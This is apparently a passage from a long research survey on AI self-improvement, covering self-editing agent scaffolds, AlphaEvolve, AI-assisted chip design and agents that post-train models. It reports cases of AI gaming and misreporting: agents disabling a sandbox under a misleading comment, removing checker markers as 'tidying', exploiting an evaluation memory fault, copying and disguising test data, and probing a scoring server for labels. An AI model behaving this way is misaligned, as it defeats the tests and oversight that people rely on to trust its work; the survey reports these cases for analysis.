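| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine did not improve on the third task, even though the researchers had adapted that system by hand to the first two.

This is good evidence that the ability to improve agents grew, not just the task score. The comparison gives an earlier and a later meta agent the same starting point and number of attempts, a control that most studies of self-improvement lack. The evolved meta agents had added a record of which changes helped and a memory for plans and lessons, both useful for almost any task. Grading skill improved by less than the 62 points, however, because the starting task agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format.

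Experience from other jobs gave the meta agents a head start, but there is little sign that the gains compounded. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 attempts, those carried over from the first two jobs reached 64 percent and those starting from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved meta agents had already reached 63 percent in 50 attempts while frozen.

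*FreeEvolve* (2026) gives mixed evidence on the same question. It evolved the instructions that an agent follows when improving other agents. Instructions evolved on tasks from a single source improved most measures but lowered the average score on a benchmark of command-line work. Instructions evolved on tasks from two sources improved every measure.

### The ceiling set by the weights

All these systems leave the model unchanged, which suggests that their performance must eventually level off. If the model can never write one part of the five-part program correctly, no number of retries will make the program work.

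Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, state this argument formally. Let V₀ be the quality of the agent's work at the start, and let V*(W) be the highest quality that any scaffold the model can build could reach with the weights W. If round t of self-editing adds a gain of η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V*(W) − V₀

If the agent starts at 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.7, it can gain at most 0.5 in total. If it keeps improving forever, its gains must therefore shrink toward zero, however good it becomes at editing itself.

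The argument depends on the assumption that the weights set such a ceiling. STOP's failure with weaker models suggests that the weights matter a great deal. Adding more agents may not help much either, if they share the same weaknesses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents built on two Claude models on 55 coding tasks. On 23 of the tasks, more than half of the agents failed, and on at least one, all 30 failed.

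Nobody knows how far changes to a scaffold can extend what a fixed model can do. A search engine supplies facts that the weights lack, and a test program can reveal errors that the model would miss. A proposed experiment is to keep one model fixed, add tools and other abilities to its scaffold one at a time, and record how many tasks it can solve at least once in many attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not run this experiment, but they did find that each further round of revision produced a smaller gain. That may not reflect a limit on the scaffold, because the unsolved tasks were also getting harder and human programmers' changes taper off in a similar way. Benchmark scores can't measure the limit either, because they stop at 100 percent even if the model could solve harder tasks.

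### How the gains could outlast the model

One reply is that a scaffold can still help after the model it was written for is replaced. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original scaffold, it solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, no better than its predecessor. In the evolved scaffold it solved 59.5 percent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which improves an agent by comparing its work with that of an agent from another line of descent, also reports scaffolds that work with other models.

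The benefit can also nearly disappear when a scaffold is moved to another model. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved for Polyglot more than doubled the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, but it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. A stronger model may already do what the scaffold makes a weaker one do. Even when a scaffold does carry over, the stronger model itself has to come from another route.

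Training models on successful runs could raise the limit on what better scaffolds can achieve. Suppose a model solves 20 out of 100 tasks in a plain scaffold and 50 in an evolved one. A laboratory could train the next model on records of those 50 successes. If the new model solves most of the 50 in the plain scaffold, the search for a better scaffold can start again from a higher score. Step-by-step reasoning developed in roughly this way. It began as an instruction in the prompt, and developers now train models to do it.

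This is the stronger reply, but it makes the loop much slower because every round has to wait for training. "Darwin Gödel Machine" leaves this step to future work, as do the papers on the other systems described here.

### Why the loop is fast

An edited scaffold takes effect as soon as the program restarts. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), edits its own tools while working on a task, so an edit can help with that same task.

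Testing takes much longer than editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to make 80 agents, or roughly four hours each, and testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Ren, Rong and colleagues removed these tests from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). Their system, ELITE, makes different edits to several copies of the same agent. A language model then reads the results, works out which changes are compatible, and combines them in one new agent. Simple checks confirm that the program runs and its tools respond.

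On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do, reached 88.3 percent. ELITE scored less than two tasks below either, and it was 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Reading code can apparently replace much of the testing, at least for coding agents, but performance collapsed without the simple checks.

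### Readable edits that add up

ELITE's method works because scaffold edits are readable. An engineer can see that a new editing tool replaces passages instead of whole files, understand why this helps, and undo the change if it causes problems.

But an engineer can read an edit and still miss what it does. The agent that removed the markers added a comment about switching to a "structured format", which looks like routine tidying to anyone who doesn't know that the checker needs the markers. In tests of STOP, GPT-4 turned off or bypassed a safety restriction in 0.42 percent of 10,000 proposed improvements. One of these edits changed `use_sandbox=True` to `use_sandbox=False`, with a comment about more efficient scoring.

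Edits also become harder to understand as they accumulate, because they can interact. Eighty edits make 3,160 possible pairs. A new retry rule might be harmless until a later edit lets the agent store its failed attempts in memory, where it finds and copies them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to follow.

Much of what an agent accumulates may not be useful. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of stored "skills", reusable instructions that often come with code. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by models gave no measurable gain. An agent that keeps everything it writes can become harder to read without becoming more capable. One remedy is to restrict self-editing to a small part of the scaffold that people can review and restore, though this also rules out some useful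 changes.

When a bad edit's effects may already have passed into a trained model, Gong and colleagues recommend tracing which later systems inherited the change and testing each one separately. Developers' safety frameworks could miss such an edit because they mostly tie new assessments to training. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that an agent could rewrite its scaffold many times without triggering a new assessment.

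## Faster computation: kernels, data centers and chips

Faster computation, like a better scaffold, leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it lets a laboratory train a larger model, run more experiments or keep more agents working for the same money. How soon it helps depends on what has improved. Engineers can start using a faster kernel within hours or days, and a better rule for allocating a data center's machines within weeks. A better circuit helps only after a factory has made the chip, which takes months to years, and a new factory takes years to build.

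### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has worked on kernels, data centers and circuits. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, some instructions, and an evaluator, which is a second program that checks and scores each candidate.
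2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Two Gemini models propose changes. The faster one contributes many ideas, and the stronger one contributes better-considered ones.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles the new programs, and the evaluator runs and scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database and can seed the next round.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps some programs that are not the best so far. For example, it can evolve several populations separately, or keep a good short program alongside a longer one that scores higher.

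AlphaEvolve edits whatever program an engineer gives it. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, it does not edit itself, so it improves mainly when Gemini does.

### Why a 23 percent faster kernel saves 1 percent

Training a model means multiplying very large tables of numbers. These don't fit into the small, fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units, so the kernel, the program that does the multiplication on the chip, cuts them into blocks. Blocks that are too large don't fit in that memory, and blocks that are too small make the chip waste time reloading the same numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the blocks for an important Gemini kernel. The kernel ran 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

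The difference arises because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. Call that part f. If "23 percent faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 × f

Given the kernel's speedup, a 1 percent cut in training time means that the kernel took up about 5 percent of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. To cut training time by a tenth, AlphaEvolve would need to speed up, by the same factor, kernels that together take up more than half of it.

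The same limit applies inside a single kernel. On Google's AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), matrix multiplication is much faster than other arithmetic. The attention mechanism needs some of the slower arithmetic between two matrix multiplications, so speeding up only the multiplications may barely change the total time, as *FlyWheel* (2026) explains.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so using it to speed up a Gemini kernel creates a feedback loop. The loop is small, because cutting a three-month training run by 1 percent saves less than a day. The expert time saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimization from weeks of engineering to days of automated experiments.

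### Kernels that beat experts, and a record that did not hold

KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark from 2025, tests whether models can replace ordinary neural network code with faster kernels. A task counts as a success only if the kernel gives the right results and beats a chosen speed. When the benchmark appeared, the best models matched the original code's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Newer tests cover other hardware, such as TPUs in *JAXBench* (2026), and agents now compete against kernels written by specialists.

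In *CAKE* (2026), an agent wrote a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, a recent form of linear attention, without seeing the official code. Its kernel ran 2.05 times as fast as the official one on average across six input sizes. The agent also cut the running time of an established expert kernel by 18 to 23 percent, making it 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The gain may have been larger on the newer design only because experts had spent less time on it. There is a limit to how fast each kernel can run, but a steady supply of new architectures and chips would give agents new inefficiencies to remove.

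Reported speed-ups also need checking. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI said its new agent wrote kernels that often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code. Outside programmers tested one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up and found it about three times slower than the original. Sakana withdrew the claims and acknowledged that its agent had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

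Such an exploit can be simple. For example, a test program may calculate the right answer, free the memory that holds it, and then run the new kernel. A kernel that allocates memory but calculates nothing may receive the same block with the answer still in it. A tester can prevent this by clearing the memory, changing the inputs and running the new kernel first.

A rough calculation can also expose an impossible result. If a kernel must read 8 gigabytes and the chip can read 8,000 gigabytes per second, the kernel needs at least a millisecond, so one that finishes in a tenth of a millisecond can't have read all the data. Sakana's researchers later published a paper on testing kernels more reliably.

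### Sharing out a data center

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines. A poor assignment can leave part of a machine unusable. Suppose a machine has 64 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory, and one job takes 60 cores and 64 gigabytes. The remaining 192 gigabytes are of little use because only four cores are left. A better rule for assigning jobs would pair that job with one that needs few cores and a lot of memory.

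AlphaEvolve found a short rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using the rule for more than a year by May 2025.

A company can test a scheduling rule in hours on records of past jobs, but a bad rule could disrupt many services at once, so introducing new rules gradually is probably worth the delay. Only part of the gain from better scheduling helps AI research, because Google's computers also run search, video and email.

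### From a specification to a working chip

Designing a chip involves more steps than writing a kernel:

1. Engineers write a specification of what the chip must do.
2. They describe the circuit in code, usually in the language Verilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code states which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock.
3. They verify the code by simulating the circuit and proving some of its properties.
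4. Design software turns the code into logic gates, places them and connects the wires. If a signal would arrive too late for the next tick, the engineers change the design and repeat the step.
5. At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to a factory, which makes masks, the patterns for printing each layer.
6. The factory makes the first chips. Engineers test them, fix any faults, order more and install them in data centers.

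Engineers compare circuit designs by power, performance and area (PPA). Power is the electricity a circuit uses, performance is how much work it does in a given time, and area is the silicon it occupies. Smaller circuits leave room for more of them on a chip.

These goals conflict. The power that a circuit uses for switching is roughly proportional to

voltage² × clock rate

so lowering the voltage by 10 percent saves 19 percent of this power at the same clock rate. But transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and the circuit may no longer keep up with its clock.

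Some changes improve a design without such a trade-off. AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog for a TPU arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 4-bit numbers is at most 15 + 15 = 30, which fits in five bits, so a circuit that reserves eight wastes three. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in a later TPU.

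### Processors designed by agents

Agents can also design a small processor from scratch. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their company's agent a 219-word specification and access to design tools. In 12 hours, the agent produced several versions of a processor core, with layouts ready for manufacturing.

The agent checked its circuit against Spike, a program that simulates how this type of processor should behave. In one test, the third value the circuit stored was wrong and went into the wrong register. The agent traced this to a jump instruction. A processor fetches the next instruction before finishing the current one, so after a jump it must discard the instruction it has already fetched. The circuit carried out that instruction anyway. An agent can search thousands of clock cycles for such a fault without tiring.

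The best core ran at 1.48 gigahertz, short of the requested 1.6, and performed about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the core's design team had tested it only in simulation and that its layout used an academic model of a manufacturing process. The core would also fit in a square 0.07 millimeters wide, and NVIDIA's H100, a large AI chip, has room for about 166,000 such squares. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the agent spent 80 hours designing a more relevant circuit that speeds up a running language model.

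### Jalapeño and AMD

In November 2026 OpenAI reported results from Jalapeño, a commercial chip that runs trained language models. GPT-4o began helping with the design in early 2025. According to ifeng's *AI Begins Optimizing Chip "Brains"* (2026), AI-proposed changes cut the area of the logic gates by about 13 percent in the chip's vector units, which process lists of numbers, and by about 10 percent in its matrix units. One redesigned multiplier was about 15 percent smaller and needed one clock cycle instead of two. Tests of the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

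A whole chip shrinks by a smaller percentage than its most improved parts. If vector units filled 10 percent of a chip and matrix units filled 30 percent, shrinking them by 13 and 10 percent respectively would shrink the chip by about 4 percent. Memory and connections would fill much of the rest of the chip.

OpenAI also worked with AMD on important blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor (GPU), which AMD's engineers had already optimized heavily. The models rewrote the RTL code and used Synopsys software to check that each circuit still did the same job. Power, performance and area improved by up to 14 percent. OpenAI estimates that this was about a year's normal progress, made in less than five months. Blocks of AMD's next leading CPU improved by less than 10 percent.

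The 14 percent figure is the best result, not the average. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacturing, but OpenAI gave no measurements from finished AMD chips. The Jalapeño results are therefore better evidence that such gains appear in finished chips, though the AMD results more strongly support the claim that AI can improve designs experienced engineers have already refined.

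OpenAI also tested five models on two small open-source processor cores, in 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra was best at improving the existing cores, and on one of them it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. All five models scored higher when they designed a core from a written specification. But in that test they could omit features, such as counters that measure performance, so the higher scores don't show that designing a new core is easier or produces a better one.

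OpenAI is now working with Synopsys to train a model, GPT-Synopsys, to use design software as a chip engineer would.

### How long Jalapeño took

OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date tape-out to late 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring in mid-2024. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026. On that schedule, the wait after tape-out is longer than the nine months of design that AI helped to shorten. GPT-4o's contributions will have taken nearly two years to reach a data center, and OpenAI's models will be several generations newer by then.

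OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the NVIDIA systems in the comparison. Most of this gain probably comes from designing the chip, memory, network and software together for one purpose. But the chip has already helped start a shorter feedback loop, in which AI writes code that runs AI models faster. AI-written versions of selected parts of a model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as versions written by human experts.

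Jalapeño cannot replace NVIDIA's chips for training new models, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* points out. It can still help develop later models by running research agents and generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The evidence is less clear for an earlier Google system, AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks of a chip. It places one block at a time and is trained by reinforcement learning to keep wires short and limit crowding. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from 1983,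 often did better. Google's team replied that the test was unfair because the San Diego researchers had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. The team also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU. That use is strong evidence that the layouts work, but not that the best older software would have done worse. Settling that question would require testing both methods on the same modern chip designs with a fair amount of computing power for each, and Google has not released its TPU designs.

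### What stays slow

Verification is often the largest part of chip development, taking more than half of the money by common estimates that Krishna and colleagues cite. A leading chip costs over $400 million in total and takes 18 to 36 months to reach the market. A mistake in silicon can require new masks and another wait for the factory, whereas software developers can fix a mistake with an update. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75 percent ran late.

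Engineers cannot practically test a chip design on every possible input. Even a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take 585 years. Engineers can prove that a multiplier is correct without trying every pair, but proofs for whole chips are much harder, so they also run software on emulators, machines that imitate the chip before it exists. For one recent AMD GPU, the emulated designs had up to 20 billion gates, according to Synopsys (2026).

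A short test can also give the wrong answer. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), an agent added circuits that predict what a processor will need next. The new core was faster than the old one in a test of 10 repetitions and stayed faster for more than 200. Then one of its predictors entered a state that it never left, and over 8,000 repetitions the new core needed almost 10 percent more clock cycles than the old one. The agent caught this by running the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire with software. A run took about 25 minutes on the FPGA and almost four hours in simulation. Better test equipment may therefore speed up this route more than a better designer would.

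*Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026), an opinion paper, predicts that fully autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved. Even if agents designed and verified chips that quickly, manufacturing, testing and installation would take as long as before, so the whole project would speed up far less.

To benefit from faster chips, a company has to replace the ones it has installed. If it replaces a fifth of them every year with chips that are twice as fast, its total computing power rises by only 20 percent in the first year and takes five years to double. A faster kernel, by contrast, can speed up work on every suitable chip as soon as engineers install the software.

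### What robots would have to do

Better designs alone don't increase the number of chips produced. Companies need more factories for that, and TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production.

Modern chip factories already move silicon wafers between machines automatically. People still install the machines, maintain them and deal with unexpected faults. To close the chip production loop, robots would have to take over this work and most of what happens outside the factory:

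- mining and purifying raw materials, and making the gases and chemicals
- building factories, power supplies and data centers
- making the production machines, including lithography machines with about 100,000 parts each
- packaging the chips and installing them in servers
- building and repairing more robots.

A single step that robots can't do can hold back the rest of production. Suppose robots and their factories could build a complete second set of themselves in three years, so that output doubled every three years. But if only people could make the mirrors for lithography machines, and they increased production by 10 percent a year, the supply of mirrors would eventually limit chip production to doubling about every seven years, unless better designs reduced the number of mirrors needed per chip.

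AI could help well before robots can do all of this, for example by finding faults in factory machines sooner. Existing factories would then produce more chips, but people would still need to build new factories.

### How far engineers can read machine-made circuits

Engineers can read most of what AI contributes to faster computation. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a short piece of ordinary code, which Google DeepMind lists as an advantage because engineers can debug it and predict what it will do. AlphaEvolve also wrote its TPU change in the language chip designers normally use.

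Chip designs are much harder to read below the level of RTL code, because design software turns that code into billions of gates and wires that nobody can follow by eye. This was true before AI, so engineers have long used equivalence checkers, which can prove that two circuits give the same output for every possible input. If an AI proposes an unusual replacement for an adder, an engineer can verify it this way without knowing how the AI produced it. Few other AI contributions to future AI systems can be checked so rigorously.

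The check requires a trustworthy circuit to compare against, and a processor designed from a specification may not have one. Wang gives the example of the instruction "preserve throughput", which could mean keeping the same average rate or producing one result at every clock tick. An agent that misunderstands the instruction may make the same mistake in both the circuit and its tests, and every test will pass. Wang therefore recommends that the agent proposing a change be unable to alter the requirements or the official tests. Otherwise it could get a circuit that is too slow to pass by lowering the required clock rate.

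## AI agents that train other models

In the last of the six routes, an agent receives a goal, a base model and some computing power, and produces a trained model. It decides for itself what data to collect, how to train and how to test the result. By contrast, an agent that writes a kernel or a set of practice problems supplies one part, and people decide how to use it.

### What full closure would mean

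An agent can complete a training job without help and still be far from building its own successor, because people chose the job. Full closure would mean that a model runs the whole process without human involvement: deciding what the next model should be good at, designing it, gathering the data, running pretraining and post-training, judging the result and deciding whether to deploy it. The new model would then do the same for its own successor. A single successful handover could depend heavily on code, data and tests that people left behind, so two in a row would be much better evidence of full closure.

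Under this definition, a loop can be fully closed while people still pay for the chips and electricity, but not if someone has to approve each release, even if that person always says yes. This definition is stricter than Duan's Level 5, which allows a human veto. A fully closed loop could also produce a worse model every time.

### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could train other models on a small scale. Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starting code or data. It could use any method, as long as it didn't train on the test questions, alter the test program or substitute a different model. There were 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks.

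In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to program. The base model scored zero on a first check. Claude found about 200,000 training examples, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test questions, and started training, which was only 38 percent complete after almost six hours. With four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It then found that the new model had failed to load because a file was missing, and used the last hour for another round of training. The final score was 37.3 percent, and the model fees came to $4.62.

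The table compares four models as post-trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, and by their own developers. Scores are percentages averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Best agent | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (requests to software tools) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
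| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The weights are such that the averages show how much of the gap the agent closed on a typical benchmark:

(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 0.36

Some of that 36 percent is less impressive than it looks. On the science questions, the agent's training raised the base models' score from 8.5 percent to the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The base models had scored below that level because they often failed to answer in the required form. Without any training, base models that saw a few worked examples in the prompt averaged 18.1 percent overall.

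Agents beat the models' developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's version, though Google was training a general assistant and the agent had to teach only one skill. The same agent repeatedly trained on this benchmark's questions, apparently by mistake, because a public copy labels them as training data. A language model checked every run for cheating, and flagged runs received the base model's score, but this kind of check can miss violations.

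The agents could choose any method, but they all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort on data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

An audit raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. Some agents copied test questions into files of supposedly synthetic examples, and one renamed functions, which hid the copying. Another agent, whose own training kept failing, submitted the developer's finished model. One noted that it was not allowed to generate data with a paid OpenAI service, then did so hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could read. Rank and colleagues point out that the best-performing agent also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro performed second best and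 had no flags, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

By March 2026, the best score had risen from 9.9 to 23.2 percent in about six months, and laboratories have released stronger models since. Researchers have also built agents specifically to train models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares such agents with general coding agents on the same 28 tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that records of agents working on them can be used as training data. A model that learned from those records would be better at training models, including, in principle, its own successor.

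### A strong student with a weak teacher

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents had to invent training methods as well as apply them. The problem was the one OpenAI had studied with GPT-4 in 2023, how to train a strong model under a weaker supervisor. People would face it if they had to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using only the teacher's unreliable labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

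(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent for about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace, access to a shared forum for findings, and a server that scored its attempts. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Prescribing a workflow also limited their progress.

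Some of the methods are simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all the labels in smaller steps, and recovered 68 percent.

The comparison favors the agents because they could submit unlimited attempts to the server that produced the final score. Some abused this by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels. Others tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the company disqualified the cheating it detected.

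Results on new problems are therefore more informative. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, still twice the human baseline. The next best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in that test as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it had recovered 78 percent in the original experiment, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. The team suspects it failed to draw out what the larger model knew, and it tried only one simple way of doing so.

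### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In August, Anthropic came closer to having a model train its successor. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers measured the behaviors with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

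Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used some 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic describes the small dataset as roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure, but that procedure also has to address behavior outside the ten categories. Sonnet 5 also optimized against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do useful post-training on a frontier model somewhat more capable than itself.

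### A model that writes its own lessons

An agent can also train itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL, in which a model writes "self-edits", meaning training data and sometimes instructions for using it. For learning facts, it works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of implications.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains briefly on the passage and the list.
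3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the lists that helped most, and so learns to write better ones.

Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 percent correct answers, barely more than no training. Adding the model's own lists raised this to 39.7 percent, and two rounds of the full procedure raised it to 47.0 percent. Lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3 percent. The model had learned how to prepare its own training material, which is a small improvement in how it learns. Further rounds produced smaller gains.

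In a test on visual puzzles, SEAL also chose training settings, such as the size of each weight update. Its self-edits led to a correct answer in 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent before it was trained to write them. The test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all eight.

SEAL falls far short of a model that manages its own development. People supply the questions used to score each edit, and *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that the rule for turning an edit into new weights stays fixed. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Testing one edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because a copy of the model has to train first, so a round of 250 edits takes two to three hours if they are tested one after another.

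### What OpenAI meant by "instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) called the new coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself", meaning that early versions of the model helped the team train and deploy later ones.

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training, and build programs that showed how the new model's behavior differed from earlier models'. Engineers used Codex to adapt the scaffold and find bugs in it. During testing, the model wrote simple programs that searched the session logs for signs of progress or frustration, and reported on the results.

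The assistance OpenAI described covers several routes at once, mainly training code, evaluation and scaffolds. OpenAI did not say that the model chose its own training data, method or goals. The assistance could have sped up development a lot, but OpenAI did not claim a closed loop. PostTrainBench comes closer to the sixth route, though its models are tiny.

### What a frontier successor would require

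The most obvious difference is scale. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in ten hours. Pretraining the K2 flagship took roughly 140,000 times as many operations, spread over many chips that can fail. An agent running that process would also have to get thousands of smaller jobs right, and OpenAI's agents still finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

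A failed run at full scale also wastes much more time and computing power. Claude lost more than half of its ten hours to a run that was too long, and still had time to recover. A laboratory that wasted the same share of a three-month run would lose about seven weeks on thousands of chips. Most of the agents described here succeeded by trying many things and keeping what worked. In the main part of the August study, each method trained for about 30 minutes, so a single GPU could test more than 4,000 methods in the time one frontier pretraining run takes. At full scale, an agent would have to predict what will work from small tests, as people do.

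This matters less for post-training, where Sonnet 5 could try 50 solutions on a frontier model in a few days. AI agents will probably automate post-training well before pretraining. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some alignment failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each test of a fix would be slow. Capabilities that are quick to measure could then improve faster than alignment.

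People also chose the goal in all of these cases, and usually the score. Chen, Wang and Qu divide this work into judging whether a result is good and deciding what is worth judging. Better graders would help only with judging results.

Anthropic has tested Claude models on smaller decisions. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked the models what they would do. A judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for a model from five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude can evidently catch some human mistakes, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would also give up many good decisions.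 Picking the next step is also easier than deciding the purpose of a new model.

### Thousands of choices and a file of weights

This route is the hardest for people to follow because the agent makes the training choices and the product is a set of weights. On the other routes, a person can inspect the contribution before it goes into a model. Here the agent may drop one kind of example, double another and change the learning rate five times before anyone looks. Claude took 104 turns to train Gemma on programming, and some agents wrote ten versions of their training script for one small task. A person may be able to read each change, but nobody can separate the effects of those changes in the weights.

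Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to keep the process readable. Before each training run, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, data and reasons, and could not revise it after seeing the results. Another model rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper's description. This makes any single method easy to study, but the agents produced 1,601 of them, and reading them all at 15 minutes each would take one person about ten working weeks. The methods also grew more complex as the search went on.

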